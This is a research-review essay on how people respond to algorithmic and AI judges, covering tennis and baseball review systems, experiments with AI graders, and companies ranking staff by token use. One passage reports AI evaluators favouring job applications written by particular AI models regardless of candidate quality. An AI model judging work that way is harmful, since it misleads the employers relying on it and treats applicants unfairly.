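Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008, 109 without review and 589 with it. They had to reconstruct the officials' original calls from the bounces, the winner of each point and a list of challenges. For example, if a player hit a ball out and still won the point, they inferred a wrong "in" call. They checked video of 43 matches and found that they had matched 136 of 144 challenges to the right point.

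With review, officials became more reluctant to call a close ball out. Without it, they wrongly called "in" about 25% of the balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, after adjustment for differences in ball speed, score and type of match. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls was 4.1 points lower with review.

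The 4.1-point fall on its own could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the 7.7-point fall in wrong "out" calls on balls 20 to 40 mm inside the line, and for the difference between the two sides of the line.

Almog and colleagues found no sign that review also made officials careless, as it might have if they relied on the machine to catch their mistakes. For balls within 100 mm of the line, officials' initial error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, from a base of about 14%, a difference that could be due to chance. Officials made more errors of one kind and fewer of the other with no loss of overall accuracy, so an employer who tracked only the total would have missed the change.

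The total also combines serves and later shots, which had different results. On serves landing within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%. On later shots landing within 100 mm, it fell by 2.3 points, though the evidence for that fall is weaker. Later shots average 83 km/h, compared with 150 km/h for serves, and paying closer attention may help more when the ball is slower.

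### Why officials called more balls in

The researchers think officials were trying to avoid the awkward ruling that follows a wrong "out" call. The figures do not fit the simpler explanation that officials wanted to be overturned less often. Challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls within 100 mm of the line and only 22% of wrong "out" calls, so an official who cared only about avoiding reversals would have called more close balls out. A leading tennis official from the period also said that nobody had instructed umpires to make more "in" calls.

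After a challenge overturned a call, officials also made that kind of call less often on close balls later in the match. Unsuccessful challenges are a useful comparison because they also put the official's call on the screen. Officials called later close balls "in" 11.5 points more often after an overturned "out" call than after an upheld one. By the same comparison, an overturned "in" call led them to call later close balls "out" 6.7 points more often, though this estimate is less certain.

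If officials especially disliked having "out" calls reversed, they should have reacted more strongly to those reversals. In one analysis they did, by 8.9 points per additional reversal. But in the comparison with upheld calls, the gap was about 5 points and could be due to chance, so the evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best.

Tennis did not introduce review at random. When the researchers compared only events observed both with and without review, the contrast between the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2 and was no longer statistically significant. That sample was much smaller, so the result neither confirms the effect nor rules it out. The data show how crews' calls changed, but they do not identify individual officials, so they cannot show whether the same people changed.

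Tennis introduced challenges, public reversals and machine review at the same time, so officials might have reacted the same way to a panel of people watching replays. Experiments such as one on caption writers judged by AI address more directly whether it matters that the judge is a machine.

### What review is worth

An organisation considering a review system might count the mistakes its staff make now and estimate how many the system would correct. This assumes staff will keep making the same mistakes. Almog and colleagues compared this kind of estimate with one based on the calls officials actually made under review. The table gives mistakes per 100 calls on balls within 100 mm of the line.

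| | Wrong "in" calls | Wrong "out" calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.89 |
| Left after corrections, if officials had not changed | 3.71 | 6.49 | 10.20 |
| Left after corrections, with officials' actual calls | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

If both kinds of mistake cost the same and correcting them costs nothing, review is worth about 3.7 avoided mistakes per 100 calls on the fixed-behaviour estimate. It is worth about 4.9 on the estimate that allows behaviour to change, which justifies about 32% more spending. Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 per court per week in 2007. At that maximum price, with 625 close calls a week, it would pay for itself if each mistake cost at least $2,174 on the fixed-behaviour estimate, or $1,645 on the other.

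The answer can reverse if one kind of mistake is worse. The officials' reaction left 0.39 more wrong "in" calls per 100 and 1.57 fewer wrong "out" calls, a ratio of about one to four. The reaction therefore makes review less valuable than the fixed-behaviour estimate if a remaining wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call. Such imbalances may be rare in tennis, but in medicine a missed disease can do far more harm than a false alarm.

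Suppose a wrong "out" call costs $400 and a wrong "in" call costs $4,000. An estimate that assumes officials don't change their behaviour would favour buying the system at the same price, because the purchase is worthwhile if a wrong "out" call costs more than $386. Accounting for the officials' reaction raises that threshold to $435, so the purchase would lose money.

Corrections can also do harm. If a replay did as much harm as the original mistake, correcting calls would gain nothing, and any benefit from checking calls would have to come from officials making fewer mistakes.

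The 32% is more an illustration of Hawk-Eye's value than a measurement of it. It is based on raw figures, in which officials' initial mistakes fell by 1.4 per 100 calls. After adjustment, the fall was 1.1 per 100 calls, which could be due to chance.

### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system, the Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS), in 2026. When a batter does not swing, the umpire behind home plate calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball otherwise. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. If a player challenges a call, ABS uses Hawk-Eye tracking to give the final ruling. According to the *ABS Dashboard* on Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call. Each team starts with two challenges and can keep challenging until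 it has been wrong twice.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, counted 8,447 challenges in the 1,974 games up to 24 August, of which 53.6% succeeded. They also analysed 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to 2026 to separate two ways an umpire can change. An umpire can move the boundary between balls and strikes, or get better at telling apart the pitches on either side of it. Their basic model is

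probability of a strike call = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*d* + *a*)/*w*))

where *d* is how many inches inside the edge of the zone the pitch was, *a* is how far outside that edge the umpire's own boundary lies, and *w* is how gradually the calls change from balls to strikes.

Suppose *w* is 1 inch and the umpire's boundary is half an inch too wide. The umpire will wrongly call strikes on 50% of pitches half an inch outside the zone and balls on 27% of pitches half an inch inside. If the boundary moves to the true edge, both error rates become 38%. For 100 pitches of each kind, total errors fall only from 77 to 76. If *w* also halves, so that the umpire distinguishes the pitches more sharply, both rates fall to 27%.

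In 2026 the edge of the strike zone that umpires called moved inwards, towards the automated zone, by more than the trend since 2015 predicted. How sharply they distinguished balls from strikes only continued its existing trend, so there was little sign that challenges had improved their eyesight or attention.

The table shows how often umpires' original calls disagreed with the automated zone on three kinds of pitch near its edge. A changeup is a slow pitch that a pitcher disguises as a fast one.

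| | Outside pitches called strikes, 2015–25 | 2026 | Inside pitches called balls, 2015–25 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Curveball | 43.5% | 29.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Changeup | 40.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

The clearest exchange of one error for another was on changeups, where wrongly called strikes halved and wrongly called balls rose by more than a third. Umpires still made fewer total errors on all six kinds of pitch in the study. Some of that improvement began before challenges were introduced. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* reports that umpires reached a record accuracy of 92.83% in 2025 and had set a record in every year of pitch tracking except 2024.

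### A standard that moved

Baseball changed its official strike zone in the same season it introduced challenges, while the lines in tennis stayed the same. The rulebook had described a three-dimensional region that depended on the batter's stance. ABS uses a flat rectangle 17 inches wide, reaching from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. *Inside Baseball* (2026) describes choosing which zone to enforce as a major hurdle in developing the system. Earlier versions that followed the rulebook more closely produced calls that players found unfamiliar.

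Lee, Han and colleagues judged calls from all twelve seasons against the 2026 zone, so some that counted as errors in earlier seasons may have been correct at the time. *Automated Balls and Strikes*, from the umpire-grading site Umpire Scorecards, describes the new system as "a formal redefinition of what a strike is". Umpires may have looked better in 2026 partly because they were aiming at the new zone. Lee, Han and colleagues adjusted their estimates of the boundary for the new definition, but could not fully separate its effect from the effect of the challenges.

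The findings on bias are mixed. Before 2026, umpires tended to call a smaller strike zone for batters with several All-Star selections and a larger one for successful pitchers, which helped both. These gaps narrowed in 2026, most clearly for batters. But umpires still called a wider zone with three balls and no strikes than with no balls and two strikes.

### How umpires and players reacted to challenges

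As in tennis, baseball umpires adjusted their calls after a reversal. When a challenge showed that a pitch they had called a ball was a strike, they widened their strike zone at that edge for the rest of the game. They seemed to tighten it after a wrongly called strike, although that estimate was less certain. Neither shift was detectable by the start of an umpire's next game, but the data could not rule out a small lasting effect.

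Pressure from challenges may also influence umpires before any call is overturned. Almog and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Michopoulos and colleagues, *Avoiding Being Caught*, as showing that uneven challenge pressure can shift umpires' thresholds within games. The pressure could be uneven if, for example, one team ran out of challenges.

Players challenged only about 5% of the calls they could have challenged. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, the fielding team challenged it 31% to 65% of the time, depending on the distance, and the batting team 19% to 30%. The fielding team challenges wrong balls and the batting team challenges wrong strikes, so an umpire who wanted only to avoid reversals would have called more strikes. Umpires called fewer strikes over the season, which suggests that the new zone influenced them more than the wish to avoid reversals.

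Teams now also have a measure of how well they challenge calls. Blum (2026), in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, reports that catchers were far more successful than batters. Baseball Savant calculated that challenges gained the Cincinnati Reds a net 16.8 runs over the season and cost Cleveland 13.4. These differences would also distort any grade for umpires based on overturned calls, since an umpire working behind a catcher who challenges well will have more calls overturned than an equally accurate colleague.

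## Experiments that replace a human judge with an AI

The tennis results don't show how much officials were reacting to a machine and how much to being corrected in public. In an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same task, pay and criteria, and vary only whether a human or an AI judges the work. Recent experiments of this kind mostly found that people behave somewhat differently when the judge is an AI, partly because of what they assume about it.

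### Captions for ChatGPT or a graduate

For *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), Almog, Lippman and Martin recruited 208 Americans in November 2024 through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each participant wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. Participants knew the judge would score each caption on how interesting, effortful and accurate it was.

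The researchers told 105 randomly chosen participants that ChatGPT would judge their captions, and told the other 103 that a graduate would. Neither group knew about the other. Everyone received $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. Afterwards, ChatGPT (using GPT-4o) and three graduate students graded every caption, regardless of which judge its writer had expected.

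| | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average caption length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's average grade, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Students' average grade, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

ChatGPT gave lower grades to people who had written for ChatGPT, while the students gave them slightly higher ones. Caption length explains part of this disagreement. Every extra 100 characters raised the students' grades by about one point and ChatGPT's by about half a point. Captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, which at that rate should have raised the students' grades by 0.22 points, but they rose by only 0.10. Compared with captions of the same length written for a human, these captions were therefore about 0.12 points worse in the students' grades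 and about 0.38 points worse in ChatGPT's.

Almog and colleagues estimate, using several versions of these grades, that quality at a given length fell by 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation. The drop is small. If one caption were picked at random from each group and both were equally long, the one written for a human would be better roughly 53% to 56% of the time.

An employer might not care about quality at a given length. If the extra characters added useful detail, the students' unadjusted grades are the better measure, and they show no harm from the AI judge. Adjusting for length can also mislead, because the judge affected how much people wrote. A 250-character caption was ordinary in the ChatGPT group but longer than average in the other group, where it may have come from a more diligent writer. The safer conclusion is that people wrote more for ChatGPT without improving the captions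 as much as the extra length would predict.

The researchers suspect that participants expected a human to prefer short, polished captions. If participants did expect this, they were wrong, because the students rewarded length twice as much as ChatGPT did.

### Outside tools

Almog and colleagues used pasted text as their main sign that a participant had used an outside tool such as a chatbot. Pasting nearly doubled under the AI judge, rising by 9.7 percentage points. The increase does not explain the drop in quality. The students gave pasted captions higher grades, so more pasting should have raised the average grade. ChatGPT also preferred the captions written for a human, both among those with pasted text and among those without.

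Pasting explains why participants were faster. Captions without pasted text took nearly three times as long as those with it, and once the researchers accounted for pasting, the two groups took about the same time.

The size of the increase in pasting is uncertain because 26 participants, who each pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, produced roughly three quarters of all pasted captions. The groups differed by about 200 pasted captions, which ten people could produce by pasting in every round.

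People may avoid tools when they expect a human judge to disapprove. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers sorted items into categories with recommendations from an AI. They relied on the recommendations in 30.5% of cases when nobody else could see whether they had. When a human resources specialist could see this, they relied on the AI 14% less often and made more mistakes.

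In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analysed nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. Applicants who submitted AI-written essays were admitted less often than comparable applicants who did not. In a separate experiment, admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed an AI had written. But the programme had banned AI, and people may disapprove less where it is allowed.

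### What the bonus rules out

Participants who thought ChatGPT was an easy marker might have tried less hard. The bonus removed this reason to try less hard, because participants competed only against captions graded by the same judge. If a lenient judge raised every grade equally, the same captions would still win. An earlier pilot instead paid participants for reaching a fixed standard, and it had similar results.

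Workers who are ranked against each other may still believe that the AI grades erratically, and that belief gives them a reason to try less hard. Suppose extra effort improves a typical caption by half a standard deviation. With a perfectly accurate judge, the caption's chance of earning a bonus rises from 30% to 49%. If half the variation in the judge's grades is random, the chance rises only to 43%, so the gain from extra effort is about a third smaller.

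Almog and colleagues suggest that people also care more about a human's approval than an AI's. They asked participants to rate, on a five-point scale, how happy a high score made them, regardless of the money. The average was 4.41 for a human judge and 4.09 for ChatGPT.

Grading all the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67, and writing and running the software took a day. The three students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total. One student would have cost about $2,160, or 185 times as much as ChatGPT. At that difference, many employers would accept slightly worse captions. They could also have a person check a sample, since one student could grade 5% of the captions for about $108.

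### The "AI assessment effect"

An AI judge can also change how people describe themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies, mostly about applying for jobs or college, with 13,342 participants. People presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI to assess them, which the researchers call the "AI assessment effect".

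In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictional college that would assess how they approached a task. On a seven-point scale, those who expected an AI assessor rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 versus 5.59 for those who expected a human) and less intuitive (4.20 versus 4.82). They also believed much more strongly that the assessor would value analysis over intuition.

People think of AI as logical and unemotional, so they expect it to reward logic. Goergen and colleagues call this assumption a "lay belief", a common-sense idea about how something works that may be right or wrong.

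People also change how they describe themselves for human assessors, but in another study they changed more than twice as much for an AI. Participants rated themselves 5.42 on average for being analytical when there was no assessment, 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI.

The researchers then tested whether the belief caused the effect. Participants hoping to join a research pool ranked eight of their attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, from 1 (most characteristic) to 8 (least). The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to 18 if someone balances the two kinds evenly, and to less if they put the analytical ones first.

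In one study, some participants first wrote down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. In a second, the researchers told some participants that it was a mistake to think an algorithm could not process emotions and intuition, and asked them for a reason it might focus on those qualities. In a third, the researchers told some participants that a human would make the final decision, without trying to change their belief about the algorithm. The table gives the median totals.

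| What the third group did or learned | Human assessor | AI assessor | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote why their expectations might be wrong | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Wrote why an algorithm might focus on intuition | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Learned that a human would decide in the end | 20 | 18 | 19 |

An instruction that questioned the belief removed the effect, and one that contradicted it reversed the effect. This is good evidence that beliefs about a judge can cause reactivity, whatever the judge rewards. But participants may have taken the instructions as a hint about what to emphasise. In a separate test, the instruction that questioned the belief closed only about half the gap in beliefs between the AI and human groups, yet it closed the whole gap in the rankings.

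### Would different people get the job?

Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer who hires only people scoring above 6 out of 7 on the analytical scale. They calculated that 27% of participants would pass if an AI assessed them but fail if a human did.

This figure is a poor guide to real hiring for three reasons. Average scores were close to 6, so a small change could move many people across the cutoff. Some would also cross it by chance, because people rarely answer a questionnaire identically twice. Finally, many employers hire a fixed number of people. If every applicant's score rises by 0.4 points, the same applicants still rank highest, so the result changes only if some people adjust more than others.

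In a representative American sample, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it did not detectably change the size of the effect, but the effect was stronger among younger people. The researchers could not detect it in those older than about 62. An employer who favours analytical self-descriptions might therefore put older applicants at a slight disadvantage.

The evidence comes mostly from online participants describing themselves, and many of the differences were small. The test closest to real hiring used two Upwork advertisements for an event planner, which drew 278 usable applications. Applicants described themselves as somewhat more analytical when the advertisement mentioned an AI assessor (4.41 out of 7, compared with 4.02 for the other advertisement), but the researchers could not guarantee that applicants were randomly assigned. De Bellis's statement in the University of St.Gallen's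 *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) that "we become what we believe AI wants to see" goes further than the studies, which show only a change in how people describe themselves.

Applicants may also be guessing wrongly about what AI evaluators reward. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that AI evaluators preferred applications from particular AI models regardless of the candidate's quality. An applicant assessed by one of those systems might gain more from using a favored model than from sounding logical. The caption writers may have guessed better if they expected AI to score longer captions higher. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that AI graders gave higher marks than human examiners did for longer essays, a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences.

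If beliefs drive the effect, laws that require employers to disclose AI assessment could trigger it. In Harvard Business Review (2026), the researchers recommend that employers explain what the AI evaluates. Such explanations might help applicants decide what to show, but a later experiment suggests that they would not make people work harder.

### Motivation under an AI judge

For *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (2026), Abel, Dawi and colleagues asked 1,491 volunteers to write messages encouraging donations to a food bank. They randomly varied whether people or an AI would evaluate the messages and whether volunteers could earn money for good ones.

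The AI judge reduced effort only among volunteers less committed to the cause, those who had given food shortages a lower priority in an earlier survey. They spent 36 seconds less on the message without performance pay and 40 seconds less with it, a drop of about 11% to 14%. More committed volunteers showed no detectable change. The researchers planned this comparison in advance, so they are less likely to have found the pattern by searching through many subgroups.

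Performance pay increased effort in general but did not close the gap in effort between volunteers judged by the AI and those judged by humans. Volunteers thought the AI was worse than human judges at recognising effective messages. Among less committed volunteers, this belief accounted for only about a quarter of the gap in writing time, so most of it remains unexplained.

Abel and colleagues also told one group, truthfully, that the AI would judge how sympathetic, emotionally moving and relatable the messages were. These volunteers became 22 percentage points more likely to expect a reward for emotional language and anecdotes. They did not work longer or rate the AI as more effective.

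This result differs from Goergen and colleagues' because the two experiments measured different things. People choose what to show based partly on what they think a judge wants. Their effort may depend more on whether they think the judge can recognise good work, and a list of criteria did little to change that belief.

Participants may also have spent less time writing partly because they used outside tools, as in the caption experiment. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models on eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, and found that models could now do most of them accurately at negligible cost. An online participant who finishes quickly may have stopped trying or had a chatbot do the work.

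Other experiments found weaker reactions. *Undergraduates’ Writing Styles Do Not Vary By Perceived Human or AI Grader* (Governale, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) compared short essays by 110 students, who thought either a human or an AI would grade them, and found no difference in style. But a study with two groups of about 55 would miss an effect of 0.28 standard deviations, the size of the difference in caption length, about two thirds of the time.

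In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 players of the video game Minecraft make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round, while an AI that followed rules about the player's progress paid 18 cents. Yet motivation and perceived fairness were not detectably lower among the players the AI managed.

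A bad rating also affected workers' sense of fairness less when it came from this AI. Perhaps people find it easier to dismiss criticism from a machine, just as the caption writers took less pleasure in praise from one. But a harsher AI, which paid only 11 cents, did reduce motivation and perceived fairness.

Abel and colleagues' volunteers reacted more strongly to criticism than the Minecraft players did. A week later, the researchers told them whether their message had scored above or below the median and invited them to write a slogan for no extra money. Among below-median volunteers without performance pay, those rated by AI spent about 20% less time on the slogan than those rated by people. Volunteers may find it easier to blame the judge because they can't check the quality of a fundraising message the way Minecraft players could see how close they had come to making the pickaxe.

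All these tasks were short, and the AI judges were early models by the standards of late 2026. People who deal with better models every day may come to trust them more. But Abel and colleagues found that frequent AI users worked no harder for the AI judge than other people did, even though they rated it as more effective.

### When a human still decides

Many employers use AI to gather information or make a first assessment and leave the decision to a person. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel studied 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. An AI voice agent interviewed some and a human recruiter interviewed others, but human recruiters evaluated all the interviews. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and those hired were no less productive.

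Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that applicants spoke more clearly to the AI, used fewer filler words and gave more relevant information. They may have been reacting to the machine, or they may have been answering better questions, since the AI also ran more structured interviews. Talking to an AI did not make these applicants look worse to the humans who judged them.

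In February 2025 GitHub, a site where programmers share code, introduced an AI reviewer that comments on proposed changes before a human accepts or rejects them. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) compared 689 project maintainers whose reviews began to include it with 1,902 whose reviews did not.

In the first month, people submitted many more changes to maintainers who had the AI reviewer. The number then fell, eventually below the comparison group's, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising. People's submissions also became smaller, adding about 14% fewer lines of code and altering 34% fewer files.

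Contributors may have split their work into pieces that the AI could review easily. Xu and colleagues found that the AI's comments were associated with faster approval of an average-sized change, but this advantage gradually weakened as changes got larger. However, maintainers chose whether to use the reviewer, and those who did may also have been changing other parts of how they ran their projects. The early surge in contributions also shows why the short experiments need longer follow-ups, since researchers who stopped after a month would have concluded that AI review makes people contribute more.

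## Technology workers ranked by how much AI they use

In early 2026 several large technology companies tracked how much each employee used AI, and some employees ran it on pointless tasks to raise their figures. People in the industry called this "tokenmaxxing", after the token, the unit of AI use. The companies soon had large bills for unneeded work, and by summer some were limiting the AI use they had encouraged that spring.

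### What a token count measures

A token is a small piece of text that an AI model reads or writes, about four characters or three quarters of an English word. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that a prompt of one or two sentences takes about 30 tokens. AI developers usually charge businesses by the token, so an employer can easily see how many each employee uses.

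Companies wanted their staff to adopt AI quickly but could not easily tell whether it was improving the work. Improvements to a product may take months to appear and have several causes, while companies can see token use every day. Some executives also treated heavy use as a sign of a good engineer. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia makes the chips that process those tokens, so it profits when other companies use more AI.

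Token use is a poor proxy for useful work, partly because AI agents tend to use more tokens per step the longer they run. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, and at each step the model typically rereads what came before. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model has processed about 10 million tokens after 100 steps and about 40 million after 200. An agent that gets stuck and keeps trying can therefore use four times as many tokens as one that finishes the same job in half the steps.

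### The leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. It tracked more than 85,000 staff and listed the 250 heaviest users, some of whom earned titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. That is more than 500 million words per person, so agents must have accounted for nearly all of it. The top user's 281 billion tokens would have cost over $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens.

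The news site The Information reported on the leaderboard on 6 April 2026, and it went offline two days later. A notice on the page said this was because someone had shared the leaderboard's data outside the company. Meta told Munis that the employee had taken it down without being asked. Meta also had an official token dashboard for software engineers.

Engineers at Meta told Gergely of "massive waste", he reported in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. They said colleagues were running agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result, and one engineer blamed some outages on carelessly generated code. Gergely estimated that the tokens Meta used in 30 days would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and perhaps over $100 million after discounts. Even the lower figure is about $1,200 per employee. One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta wanted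 the extra use because records of real coding sessions could help train its next coding model, but offered no direct evidence.

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Its Kirorank leaderboard ranked staff by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI coding platform, and heavy users could earn badges, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reports that some employees used MeshClaw, an internal tool for building agents, to automate unnecessary tasks.

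Amazon told employees that their token use would not count in performance reviews. Several told the Financial Times they worried that managers were watching it anyway (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*).

Amazon closed the Kirorank leaderboard in May. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." The company said the leaderboard had never been a formal or approved tool. Yet according to 404 Media, Amazon said in its internal announcement that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Several employees suspected that the real reasons for the closure were cheating and cost, and some admitted cheating.

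### Status, fear and experiment

The titles at Meta and the badges at Amazon gave people a reason to compete for status. Meta engineers told Gergely that those at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, which colleagues could see because they could read the prompts.

Other people only wanted to avoid looking like reluctant users. A fairly new engineer at Microsoft, which also tracked token use, was worried about job security. The engineer asked AI questions that the documentation already answered and had it build prototypes of features that would never be used. The engineer also gave an agent tasks that would have been much faster to do by hand, and the agent failed at them.

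Salesforce, which sells business software, set a minimum for how much each person should spend on AI. One of its engineers told Gergely that a desktop tool showed each person's spending and the minimum. In one week the minimum was $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. Some staff met it by asking the tools for software unrelated to their jobs.

Salesforce employees could also look up what their colleagues spent, and many aimed to be slightly above average. This is more expensive than meeting a fixed minimum, because the average rises as people try to exceed it. If every engineer spent 5% more than the previous month's average, spending would rise by about 80% in a year, even if the work stayed the same.

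Some heavy users were trying to find out what AI could do. Farhan Thawar, head of engineering at the e-commerce company Shopify, said he wanted to know why someone had spent $1,000 in a month, because they might be building something great with a team of agents. At Microsoft, some of the most senior engineers were among the top five token users, although people at that level had generally written little code before. These engineers may have been experimenting, setting an example or enjoying the competition.

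These motives need different remedies. Closing a leaderboard removes the titles, but the Microsoft engineer would still have a reason to inflate the count as long as managers could see it. The reporting relies on a small number of mostly anonymous employees, so it does not show how common each motive was.

### A target without a rule

Employees can treat a number as a target before anyone tells them to. Meta's leaderboard was unofficial, but the company had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026 and had introduced bonuses of 200% or more for the best performers. An employee could reasonably guess that ranking high would help. One person at Amazon told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they were not using AI enough.

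Inflating the count can make sense even for someone who mostly believes the company's assurances. An engineer who sees a 5% chance that a low count will cost them $10,000 in pay faces an expected loss of $500. Setting an agent to work on a pointless task takes a minute or two, and the employer pays for the tokens. If the engineer values that time at $10, inflating the count is worthwhile unless they think the chance of losing the pay is below 0.1%, and a personnel department's assurances are unlikely to make people that certain.

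Many law school deans were in a similar position, because they thought the U.S. News method was poor but expected other people to act on it. The fear can also come true, because inflated counts raise the average, as with the scanning tricks in Amazon's warehouses, and workers who have changed nothing fall below it. A manager who never meant to judge anyone by token use may then start to wonder what is wrong with those workers.

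In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) published an October memo to Amazon staff about how to use and measure AI. The memo calls metrics such as token use, adoption of AI tools and number of code changes "deeply flawed", and warns that they could raise costs if people treated them as targets. But it also tells engineers that it is appropriate to use these metrics, with care, when thinking about their careers.

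*Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) points out that the memo does not say whether Amazon uses the metrics in formal reviews or promotions. Ambitious engineers would probably monitor them either way.

### The case for counting, and the evidence on output

The best argument for tracking AI use is that some people will not try a new tool without a push. Conaway (2026) makes this argument in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for DORA, a research programme on software teams. In a DORA report, about 30% of developers trusted AI's output only a little or not at all. A leaderboard is a fairly low-stakes way to get reluctant developers to experiment. It can also identify skilled users who could teach the others.

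Shopify seems to have got these benefits from a leaderboard it introduced in 2025, when AI tools were less capable and developers had less reason to try them. Gergely, who is otherwise very critical of tokenmaxxing, thinks the leaderboard worked well.

This argument is strongest early in AI adoption. Once most people use AI every day, few reluctant users remain, but a leaderboard still rewards everyone else for using more. Conaway concludes that the drawbacks of leaderboards largely outweigh the benefits. DORA also heard of developers hiding their best prompts from colleagues to stay ahead of them, which makes it harder for a team to learn from its most skilled users.

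There is little good evidence on whether people who use more tokens get more done. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". That figure is Bosworth's estimate for one engineer, whom he picked for being exceptional.

Amazon claims more broadly in its memo that token use and similar metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter". It attributes this partly to higher productivity in the teams that have embraced AI most. But good teams may adopt new tools sooner. Counting code changes as output, if Amazon did so, would also inflate the correlation, because AI makes it easy to produce more of them, whether or not they are useful.

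A positive correlation can also hide a lot of waste. The table shows an invented company with 100 engineers.

| Number of engineers | Tokens per engineer each month | Tasks each engineer finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 60 | 10 million | 12 |
| 20 | 50 million | 12 |

The correlation between tokens used and tasks finished is 0.46, but the heaviest users finish no more tasks than the middle group, despite each using 40 million more tokens. Those extra tokens make up half of the company's total.

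The memo's advice to managers would help here. According to Tilo, it tells them to look at the 10th percentile of AI adoption to find out why those teams are not using AI effectively, and at the 90th to check whether heavy use is producing matching gains. In the invented company, looking at the lightest users might identify people who would benefit from AI, unless they finish fewer tasks for another reason, such as having harder ones. Checking the heaviest users' gains would reveal the waste.

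Reports from elsewhere suggest that heavy spending on AI often brings poor returns. O'Brien (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* that companies using AI for everything saw costs rise without a similar rise in productivity. Conaway cites a claim by the writer Adnan Masood that the teams with the biggest token budgets often deliver only slightly more software at ten times the cost. Neither source shows how much of the waste came from leaderboards. A company could find out by introducing a leaderboard in randomly chosen teams and comparing their output with that of the other teams.

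### Caps and new measures

*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were all limiting how much AI their employees could use. Meta's limits came about ten weeks after the leaderboard closed. *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month* (Landymore, 2026) reports that one Microsoft employee spent $28,000 in 28 days, before the company cracked down. An unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limits, according to an Axios report cited in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

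A cap controls the bill, but it restricts an engineer doing valuable work as much as one running pointless tasks. Shopify's limit is more flexible. If an employee's spending jumps within a day, the company can cut off their access, and the employee can restore it if the spending was intentional. Thawar told Gergely that this had caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's own systems.

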